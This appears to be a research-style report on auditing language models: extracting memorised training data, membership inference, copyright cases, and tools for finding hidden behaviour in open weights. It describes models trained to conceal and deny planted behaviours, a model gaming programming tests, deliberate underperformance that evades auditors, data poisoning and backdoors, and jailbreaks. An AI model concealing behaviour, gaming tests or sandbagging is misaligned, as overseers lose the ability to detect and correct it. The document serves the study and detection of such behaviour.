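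Researchers can sometimes extract training data without the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers who could only query Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered two entire books nearly word for word, the same Harry Potter novel and *1984*. They first had to jailbreak the model, which means prompting it in a way that gets round its refusals. The study tried only fourteen books, and its method gives a loose lower bound on what a model has memorised.

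### Telling memorisation from good prediction

The threshold of 0.1 per cent was a cautious guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a direct comparison between text in a model's training data and similar text that can't be in it. The paper used Olmo 2 32B, because that model's training data is public, and compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before data collection ended with 5,000 from articles dated later.

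In a test of completing 10 tokens, Olmo 2 succeeded on 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on and 1.84 per cent of unseen passages, so a researcher who tested only the training passages would have considerably overstated memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 per cent came from a single supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data.

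For whole books, the team compared each one with a newer book by the same author. They matched *The Hunger Games*, for example, with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the newer book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven". The most predictable passages in the newer books had probabilities between 10^−27 and 10^−21 under Llama 3.1 70B. Passages in an older book are evidence of memorisation if they are more probable than the most predictable passage in its newer match. Such passages make up 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*.

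Hardly anybody could extract most of that text by sampling. For a passage with a probability of 10^−21, an auditor would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Within 100,000 attempts, they could expect to get only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Someone with the weights can measure the probability of the remaining passages in one pass through the book, without having to generate them.

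Exact matching misses near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B continues exactly in 14.3 per cent of attempts. Including two other continuations that differ only trivially from the original raises the total to 35.8 per cent. For Olmo 2 32B, counting near copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

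People outside the field have begun to rely on such figures, some of which are weak. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper about fine-tuning models to make them recite books, reported that some models could reproduce 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper objects that the measure counted any run of five matching words, pooled over a hundred attempts per excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. He accepts the paper's longest matches, some hundreds of words long, as real extraction. But without a test on books the models weren't trained on, nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 per cent was memorised. He published his criticism because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked him about the paper.

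### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Models do not memorise most of their training text closely enough for these methods to find it. Membership inference looks for a weaker sign, which is that a model predicts a text slightly better than it would have without training on it. It works like any other hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the text was not in the training data. The statistic is usually the loss, the average of −ln(p) over the tokens, which is low when the model predicts the text well. To find out what the loss looks like when the null hypothesis is true, the auditor calculates it for comparison texts that the model is known not to have trained on. Then

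p-value = (1 + number of comparison texts with a loss at least as low) / (1 + number of comparison texts)

If 2 of 99 comparison texts have a loss as low as the suspect text's, the p-value is 3/100. An auditor who accuses the developer whenever the p-value is 5 per cent or less will wrongly accuse them over at most 5 per cent of the texts they didn't use. A stricter limit lowers this false-positive rate, but the auditor then misses more of the texts the developer did use.

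The loss on its own is a poor test of whether a text was in the training data, because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard contract may have a lower loss than a strange poem even if only the poem was in the training data. The strongest tests correct for this with reference models. Researchers train many models on random halves of a corpus, so that about half of the models are trained on any given text. They then compare the target model's loss on the text with the losses of the models that were trained on it and of those that were not.

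Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this on an unusually large scale, with more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion weights. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When the models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the best AUC was 0.699, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

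An invented example shows why the strongest test can do so badly. Suppose a text's average loss is 2.90 for models that trained on it and 2.95 for models that didn't, and differences in random seeds and the rest of the training data give each group a standard deviation of 0.05. If both groups follow a bell curve, a loss of 2.90 is only 1.65 times as likely for a model that trained on the text as for one that didn't. Training on the text more than once widens the gap. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

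Randomness in training contributes to this problem, but randomness in sampling doesn't, because the auditor knows the target model's loss exactly and gains nothing by measuring it again. The auditor doesn't know what the loss would have been if the developer had left the text out, and can't learn this from one set of weights. Most outsiders can't afford to train even one comparable model. This limitation rules out the strongest tests, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes it as the usual position of an auditor.

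### Comparison texts and markers

Without reference models, a test's reliability depends on the comparison texts, which must be absent from the training data but otherwise just like the suspect text. Researchers have often used texts written after the model's data collection ended, and some reported an AUC of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues point out that newer texts also differ in subject and vocabulary, so such a test may only be detecting their age. Under controlled conditions, the same tests often did barely better than guessing.

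*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) turns this into a general objection. A rights holder starts with a real text and then tries to assemble a set from which it could equally well have been drawn, but cannot show that the set is fair. The paper proposes choosing the text at random beforehand. A newspaper could write 1,000 nonsense sentences by the same method, pick one at random, hide it on its website and keep the other 999 private. If a developer never trained on that page, the hidden sentence has a one in a thousand chance of having the lowest loss of the thousand. The newspaper can rely on that figure without knowing anything about the model's design or its other data.

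Researchers call such a marker text a canary. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used a similar design inside a training run, with random watermarks in part of the data and 1,000 others held back for comparison. Markers can't help an author whose book developers have already copied. A marker that appears only once in the training data may leave almost no trace, and a valid comparison doesn't make a faint trace stronger. Repeating the marker would strengthen the trace, but developers often remove duplicates before training.

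A developer might also dispute a positive result by producing training records. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a log of training that yields the same model without the disputed text. A forged log would still not explain why the one published marker did better than 999 unpublished ones.

### Testing a whole collection

Publishers usually want to know about thousands of documents, and testing them one at a time can produce many false accusations. A test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would wrongly flag about 50 of 1,000 articles that a developer never used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) combines tests for a document, for a collection and for the suspicious documents within it.

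They first divide each document into chunks and give each chunk a p-value. To score the document, they average a function of the chunk p-values that grows steeply as these approach zero:

T = average of cot(π × p-value)

If one chunk of ten has a p-value of 0.001 and the others have p-values of 0.5, the first contributes 318 and the others contribute nothing, so T is about 32. An ordinary average of the p-values would be 0.45, hiding the one revealing passage. Comparing T with the scores of documents known to be absent from the training data then gives a p-value for the whole document.

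To list suspicious documents, the method sorts the m document p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than r × q / m, and flags every document up to that rank. With 50 documents and q at 10 per cent, a document flagged alone must have a p-value of 0.002 or less, but if ten are flagged, the highest of their p-values can be up to 0.02. On average, at most 10 per cent of the flagged documents will be flagged wrongly.

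| Documents tested | Model | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from pretraining | Pythia-6.9B | 0.755 | 15.6% |
| Synthetic texts, fine-tuning, ten passes | Pythia-2.8B | 0.848 | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning, two passes | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.970 | 53.5% |

Training data is easier to detect in a collection of documents than in a single document. When half of the papers in a collection came from Pythia's training data, the collection test detected this in about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and in practically all collections of 100. Yet the method could identify fewer than 10 per cent of the individual papers that Pythia had trained on. A publisher could therefore have strong evidence that part of its archive had been used without being able to tell which articles.

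These guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that an unused document under test and a comparison document could swap places without changing the odds. When Niu and colleagues added more long answers to the medical comparison set, the share of false accusations exceeded the 10 per cent limit in collections with few real members. The framework controls errors only if the auditor supplies suitable comparison documents. To fit the chunk scores, the auditor also needs some documents whose status is already known, for instance from the developer.

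### Traces in the token table

All these tests need a candidate text. An auditor without one can still find clues in the model's input lookup table, which holds one row of numbers for each token. If this table is separate from the output table, a training text can affect a token's row only if the text contains that token. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. If each step shrank an unused row by 0.01 per cent, 30,000 steps would leave it at about 5 per cent of its original length. A very short row therefore suggests that the token hardly ever appeared in the training data.

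OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in 2025 without their training data. Lennart Finke examined their token table that year in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. He found a group of tokens whose rows had very small norms, and these tokens had probably never occurred in training. The non-English tokens with the largest norms included Chinese phrases typical of pornographic and gambling websites, and he concluded that the training data had contained such text.

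That conclusion is plausible but rests on indirect evidence. A phrase becomes a single token because it was frequent in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may not be the text that trained gpt-oss. The length of a row is better evidence about training, although it also depends on the starting weights and the training settings. Neither shows which websites the phrases came from, or whether the model saw whole pages of spam or only spam within ordinary pages.

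### Whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, two courts reached different answers on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. In GEMA v OpenAI, a German society that manages music rights sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which OpenAI's models had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court inferred that the models had memorised the lyrics, and held that lyrics fixed in the weights this way are copies under German law, even though the weights consist only of numbers. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

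In Getty Images v Stability AI, Getty argued that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were a transformed version of its photographs. Stability replied that the weights record statistical relationships, from which nobody can reconstruct the originals. The English High Court held that the model doesn't contain or store copies of the images, according to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*. Getty lost on this point because an "infringing copy" must at some time have contained or stored the work, as Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains.

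The difference partly reflects the evidence as well as the law. The Munich court had the lyrics as output it could examine. Getty had dropped its claim about outputs during the trial, after Stability blocked the prompts in question. It also dropped its claim about training because it lacked proof that any training had taken place in Britain, and Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* notes that Stability's limited record-keeping had made this harder to prove.

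The measurements on books support the Munich court's reasoning for works that a model can reproduce at length. When Llama 3.1 70B writes out a novel from half a line, the text can only have come from the weights. The measurements also support Stability's description for the many works from which no measurable passage can be extracted. Cooper and colleagues conclude that whether the weights contain a copy depends on the particular model and book, which makes class actions a poor way to decide the question. That is more convincing than a single rule for all weights, but measurements can't settle the legal question of whether text that takes 10^21 attempts to extract should count as a copy.

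The answer under English law may change. The trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the case was about to reach the Court of Appeal.

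## Finding hidden behaviour in published weights

A model's weights determine how it behaves as well as what text it can recite. Some of that behaviour may be hidden, meaning that ordinary use and direct questions do not reveal it. For example, a model might favour one country in conversations about foreign policy and deny doing so when asked. An auditor who can only send queries would find this only by happening to ask about the right topic. Access to the weights allows other methods of searching, though researchers disagree about how much these add.

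### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only query it. Nobody can try every input, so auditors try the ones that seem relevant and miss the failures they didn't think of. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw.

The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently when the user claims to be conservative or liberal. The auditor can query the model and compare its answers to a list of questions, but finding no difference is little evidence about other questions. With the weights, the auditor can train a classifier to tell the two kinds of user apart from the model's internal values. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no basis for treating the users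 differently, which would be stronger evidence than any list of answers. But a failed classifier may only mean that the auditor picked the wrong kind, and a successful one shows only that the model has the information, not that it uses it.

Open weights can also help people test closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open-weight models. They used gradients to find inputs that broke an open model, then sent the same inputs to the closed ones.

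Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur make a more moderate case in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because it protects trade secrets, and that whether an auditor needs more depends on the hypothesis being tested. This is sensible for many audits. For example, an auditor can check whether a hiring model scores equally qualified men and women differently by submitting matched applications and comparing the scores, and the weights would add little.

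An auditor with the weights can still send every query that a black-box auditor can, so in principle the extra access can't make an audit worse. But auditors have limited time, and examining the model's internal values leaves less of it for asking the model questions. Researchers can measure whether the weights are worth that time.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Most white-box tools work on activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce for each token, because activations show what the model computes from a particular text.

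A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher collects activations from two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and fits a row of weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · h + b

is positive for one kind and negative for the other, where h is the activation. The classifier in the sycophancy example is a probe. It can only look for something that the auditor has already thought of and can illustrate with examples.

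A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training forces nearly all the f values to zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is strong. For example, a feature might be strong mostly in passages about government regulation.

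Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. A researcher might, for example, subtract the average activation for dishonest replies from the average for honest ones, then add the difference to the activations while the model writes. If the difference captures honesty, the model may then reveal something it would otherwise deny.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor gives it an activation and asks what the activation is about.

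Auditors can also compare a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the differences in activations between the two versions, it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than methods that used only prompting. The comparison requires the earlier checkpoint, which an open-weight release may not include.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

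To compare such tools, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, invented citations on AI safety, and criticism of AI regulation whenever the conversation concerns specific legislation.

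The team planted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them again to hide it. A milder method trained the model on denials, and a stronger one also penalised the original admissions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models.

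An agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the audits. It could always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second language model judged whether any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was true. The team ran each of 13 tool configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

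Three of the tools don't use the model's internal values. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. With user-turn sampling, the model writes what a user might say next. With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. The team tested each tool in a plain version, where the agent wrote its own prompts, and an automated ("scaffolded") version, where another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

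| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, plain | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box configurations were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into next-token probabilities. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering, based on prompts that drew out admissions, did best. Each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The results varied with how the team had trained the model:

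| How the team planted and hid the behaviour | White-box average compared with plain chat | Automated text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder hiding | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger hiding | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Conversations, milder hiding | About the same (34%) | Modest gain at best |
| Conversations, stronger hiding | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above plain chat |

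Automated text completion has a high overall score because it does well on the models trained on documents. When one of these models writes raw text, it tends to produce text like the documents that describe its hidden behaviour. Given the two scores above 80 per cent on these models, the overall score of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. Few real developers would train a model on thousands of descriptions of a behaviour they wanted to hide, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how the method would perform on their models.

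The best tool depends heavily on the behaviour. In the document-trained model that criticised AI regulation, with milder hiding, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits using plain chat. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders, which brought up features about AI governance, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with automated text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the automated tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

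Sheshadri and colleagues classify the three best tools as black-box, but these tools need more control than a chat window gives. One of them, prefilling, means writing part of the model's reply. The other two involve leaving out or rearranging the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can use all three, because they control every token that enters the model, whereas an auditor of a closed model can use them only if the company's service accepts such input. Published weights can therefore help even an auditor who doesn't examine the model's activations.

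### When the agent has the evidence and misses the behaviour

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arose partly because the agent hardly used some of the tools. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the model would have started with anyway. The automated versions did better because they did not rely on the agent to think of good prompts.

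Other tools misled the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. When the agent read the summaries of Petri's conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. In half of those audits, it checked ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. On the document-trained models with milder hiding, the agent did 5 percentage points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

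Sometimes the agent saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and code and never gave it an impossible problem.

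AuditBench notes that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Its results show what one fairly small model could do with these tools, and a more capable model might do more with them. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of its activations. Behaviour that develops gradually over the whole of training might leave a fainter trace. None of the 13 configurations compared a model with its earlier version, so AuditBench can't show how much such a comparison would have helped.

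Some evidence also supports white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. When an auditor tests what such a model can do, the model underperforms on that test too.

### Reading weights as text

The tools in AuditBench all require the auditor to run the model. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could identify what a small network did from its weights, given as a list of numbers. In one test, Astra identified the video game that each of four networks had learned to play.

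Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated and extended this work in three days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance after the team shuffled the weights. However, most of the information came from the first layer. Each weight there belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, and the weights for squares where that object never appears stay at their small starting values. Anyone who plots the size of these weights can see the paddle along the bottom of Breakout.

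The team then trained networks on games that Astra had not encountered in this form. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra correctly located all nine holes, but it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to hit it. An auditor would usually care more about that kind of mistake than about the layout of the board.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a backdoor in this way. They trained two small Olmo 3 models with 190 million weights each, one on clean text and one with poisoned documents mixed in throughout. The poison, the same as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, made the model write gibberish after a keyword. They made a third model by adding some poisoned training to the end of the clean model's training. Astra could open the weight files but could not run code, and it was told that one of the two models it was given was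 poisoned. In a harder test, it had to choose between two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves. One adapter was harmless, for instance making the model explain everything as if to a child, and the other made the model lie or run a scam.

| Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
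| The model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| The malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | 73% |

The last column treats every attempt as an independent test, which overstates the evidence. All ten attempts in the first row used the same pair of models, and the 32 in the third row came from four adapters. The first result shows that Astra can reliably spot this poisoned model, but not how many others it would recognise.

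Astra never found the keyword or described what any poisoned model or malicious adapter did. It recognised the first poisoned model from a few reserved tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. Their rows in the token table looked trained in the poisoned model and untouched in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish payload, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. A different payload might have left no such trace. Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model poisoned afterwards to stop writing early.

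A real auditor would also have no clean twin for comparison and would not know in advance that a model had been poisoned. The auditor could still notice a few oddly trained tokens, but would have to decide whether they were signs of poisoning.

Results on subtler behaviour conflict. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3, a model with 270 million weights, and asked which one had learned to agree with its users. Astra failed in all four attempts. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 on three new pairs, and Claude chose correctly in all six attempts. Random guessing would achieve that 1.6 per cent of the time. Kundu trained his own models and supplied the vocabulary and the token table, so the difference in results may have little to do with which language model read the weights.

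Length is another obstacle. In the most compact format Kundu used, each weight took about 2.6 tokens. At that rate, Instella's 3 billion weights would take up nearly 8 billion tokens.

Goworek and colleagues found one kind of network that language models can read completely. Astra can write a network for Breakout directly by planning a strategy and choosing weights to carry it out. In one such network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are not zero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 independently translated it back into an ordinary program, and both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. In a network trained in the usual way, almost no weights are zero and none were chosen to carry out a plan. Both kinds of network consist of numbers and run without chance, so one is easier for people to read because of how it was made.

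### Small networks that need only queries

Takehi and colleagues let Astra run code in only some of their experiments, which made it hard to tell how much the weights themselves had helped. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the effect of running code from the effect of having the weights. They trained small networks to predict whether simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month. Like the hospital's readmission model, the networks calculate a score that converts into a probability, but they have between 105 and 38,401 weights, and no single weight has an obvious meaning.

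Most networks contained one planted relationship. In some, one laboratory value had no effect up to 6 and added 0.9 to the score for each unit above that. Astra had to describe what the network computed. When it could only read the weights, it found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts, and explained that it could not do the calculations it had planned.

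With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the relationship in all 39 attempts on networks that had one, including the largest networks, and never reported one in the 21 attempts on networks without it. Astra did just as well in the 18 of these 60 attempts where the tool returned only the network's predictions and kept the weights hidden.

The same was true of an audit for bias. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. The network's risk score for this group was 1.6 too low, which would turn a 50 per cent risk into 17 per cent. With the calculation tool, Astra found the group in all six attempts, three of them without the weights. A short program that searched combinations of patient characteristics also found it, in under a second, though it put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65. The program's designers knew what sort of group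 to look for, whereas Astra had to devise its own search.

Query access did so well here partly because the networks have at most 20 inputs, which form at most 190 pairs. To look for interactions, a program can try ten values of each input in a pair while holding the others at typical values. Testing every pair this way takes at most 190 × 100 = 19,000 predictions. The networks are also smooth, so patients with similar values get similar scores, and a grid of test points is unlikely to miss much. Liu and Yang acknowledge that both properties may have made the task easier.

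The study is good evidence that a hospital could audit a small risk model without its weights, but the conclusion may not extend to language models. Instella, for example, could receive about 10^47 different inputs of only ten tokens, and changing one token can set off a backdoor in a language model.

Even a small network can hide a narrow trigger. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks with eight inputs to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should check. They planted flaws in 18 of them and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find the flaws from the weights and the written rules, without running any code. It found all 15 flaws in which the network ignored a rule or used the wrong threshold, but only one of the three triggers. The triggers made the network pass certain faulty requests without a physicist's check when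 the volume of the treatment target was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, little more than 1 per cent of the full range of 80 to 400.

Claude found the ignored rules and the wrong threshold faster by testing a network on requests it had designed than by reading the weights. Confirming that a network worked properly, which is often the purpose of an audit, was harder for Claude than finding a flaw. It declared only two of five working networks sound without the researchers pressing it for a verdict.

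### Detectors for backdoors

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a general-purpose language model, the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, to inspect the weights of other networks. They converted each row of a network's weights into an input that the model could process like a token, then trained it to answer questions such as whether the network had dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention layer. The training set contained about 4,400 tiny networks, some healthy and some with harmless defects. None had a backdoor, because the team wanted to test whether the model would recognise a kind of fault that was absent from its training.

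They tested it on four types of backdoor and compared it with simple statistics of the weights. The table gives the AUC for telling networks with a backdoor from clean ones. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Backdoor | Weight Oracle | Best simple statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| The same, trained to look normal to the statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
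| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.774 | 0.595 |

The simple statistics work well on the backdoor they were designed for but do little better than guessing on the last two. The detector holds up better when the attacker does something unexpected, which matters to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to look for.

The method also raises many false alarms. In a separate test on the first type of backdoor, where its AUC was 0.93, a setting that caught 94 per cent of the backdoors also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about 95 per cent of the flagged networks would be clean. Each test network has only about 2,000 weights besides its token table, and Kabra and colleagues expect the method to need an impractical amount of computation beyond a few million.

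Better detectors can't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights. Draguns and colleagues (2024), cited by Kabra and colleagues, designed backdoors for language models that no efficient method can trigger without knowing the secret. These results concern attackers who deliberately use cryptography, so they aren't evidence that a bias or an accidental flaw would be equally hard to find.

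### Tracing a fault through open files

Published files can also help an auditor find the cause of a fault that queries have already exposed. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) examined neural networks that estimate how much each power station on a grid should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking physical limits.

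Peng and Nair tested whether a model's answer changes when the same grid is described differently, such as by renumbering its junctions. They tried 13 such changes on 17 configurations, two with published trained weights and 15 with random weights for comparison. Every configuration gave inconsistent answers for at least six of the changes. In one of the trained models, GridSFM-Open, reordering the rows of the input typically changed the cost implied by the plan by 23.4 per cent. None of its plans satisfied all the physical limits, so this figure measures inconsistency, not money that an operator would lose.

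Anyone able to query the model could have discovered this, because the test only compares outputs. To find the cause, Peng and Nair used the published code and weights. They first shuffled the list of connections after the program had prepared its inputs, and the predictions stayed the same, which pointed to the preparation code as the source of the problem. There they found an indexing bug that counted lists of connections instead of the connections themselves. They also found three questionable design choices, one of which recorded a direction even for power flows so close to zero that rounding error determined it.

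They then checked the explanation on one renumbered grid by replacing the prepared inputs with the corresponding ones from the original numbering. Replacing the first group of inputs only reduced the measure of inconsistency from 30.477 to 30.471. After they also replaced the inputs that record which connections form loops, it fell to 0.00005. For some of the other changes, the same replacements left a substantial inconsistency.

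The weights of GridSFM-Open were useful mainly for comparing the trained model with a version that had random weights. Both failed the same tests, so training had not caused the failures, although it had made most of them larger. The identified faults were in the code that prepares the inputs, so studying the weights alone would not have revealed them.

Peng and Nair have not yet tested a corrected version. The weights may have adapted to the faulty inputs, so correcting the code could worsen the model's predictions until someone retrains it.

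## Predicting how a model will behave in use

People who use a model need to know how it will respond to their own inputs, most of which no auditor has tried. Widder and colleagues say that no one can predict this exactly from weights, code and documentation. An auditor with the weights can come very close for a single input, but the number of other inputs makes it hard to do this for all of them.

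### The odds for one prompt

An auditor with the weights can calculate the probability of any particular reply to a fixed prompt, so random sampling is not the main obstacle to prediction. It does slow the auditor down when a behaviour is rare and could be worded in many ways, because the auditor must then generate a great many replies to estimate how often it occurs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models trained to refuse them. They took one greedy reply to each request and then 10,000 random ones, and another language model judged which replies were harmful.

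| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the replies in the last column may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to get a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

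Ten thousand replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use the weights to get the same estimate from fewer. They steer the model away from refusing, which produces an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They sample from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

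The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates the original model's chance of a harmful reply. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose only one reply is harmful, with a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the unsafe version. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it should appear about 100 times, with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 each time. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the reply's probability under the original model. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely not contain the reply.

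In the experiments, the method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works less well if the unsafe version of the model misbehaves in different ways from the original, so the team searched for the steering strength that gave the most reliable estimates. They have not yet tried the method on conversations of several turns or on models that reason at length before answering.

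The same study contains the best evidence that an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to rewordings of it. The team had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, much as different users might. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent in the worst rewording. An auditor who knew the exact odds for the original wording could still have been badly wrong about what the next user would get.

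### What a clean test proves

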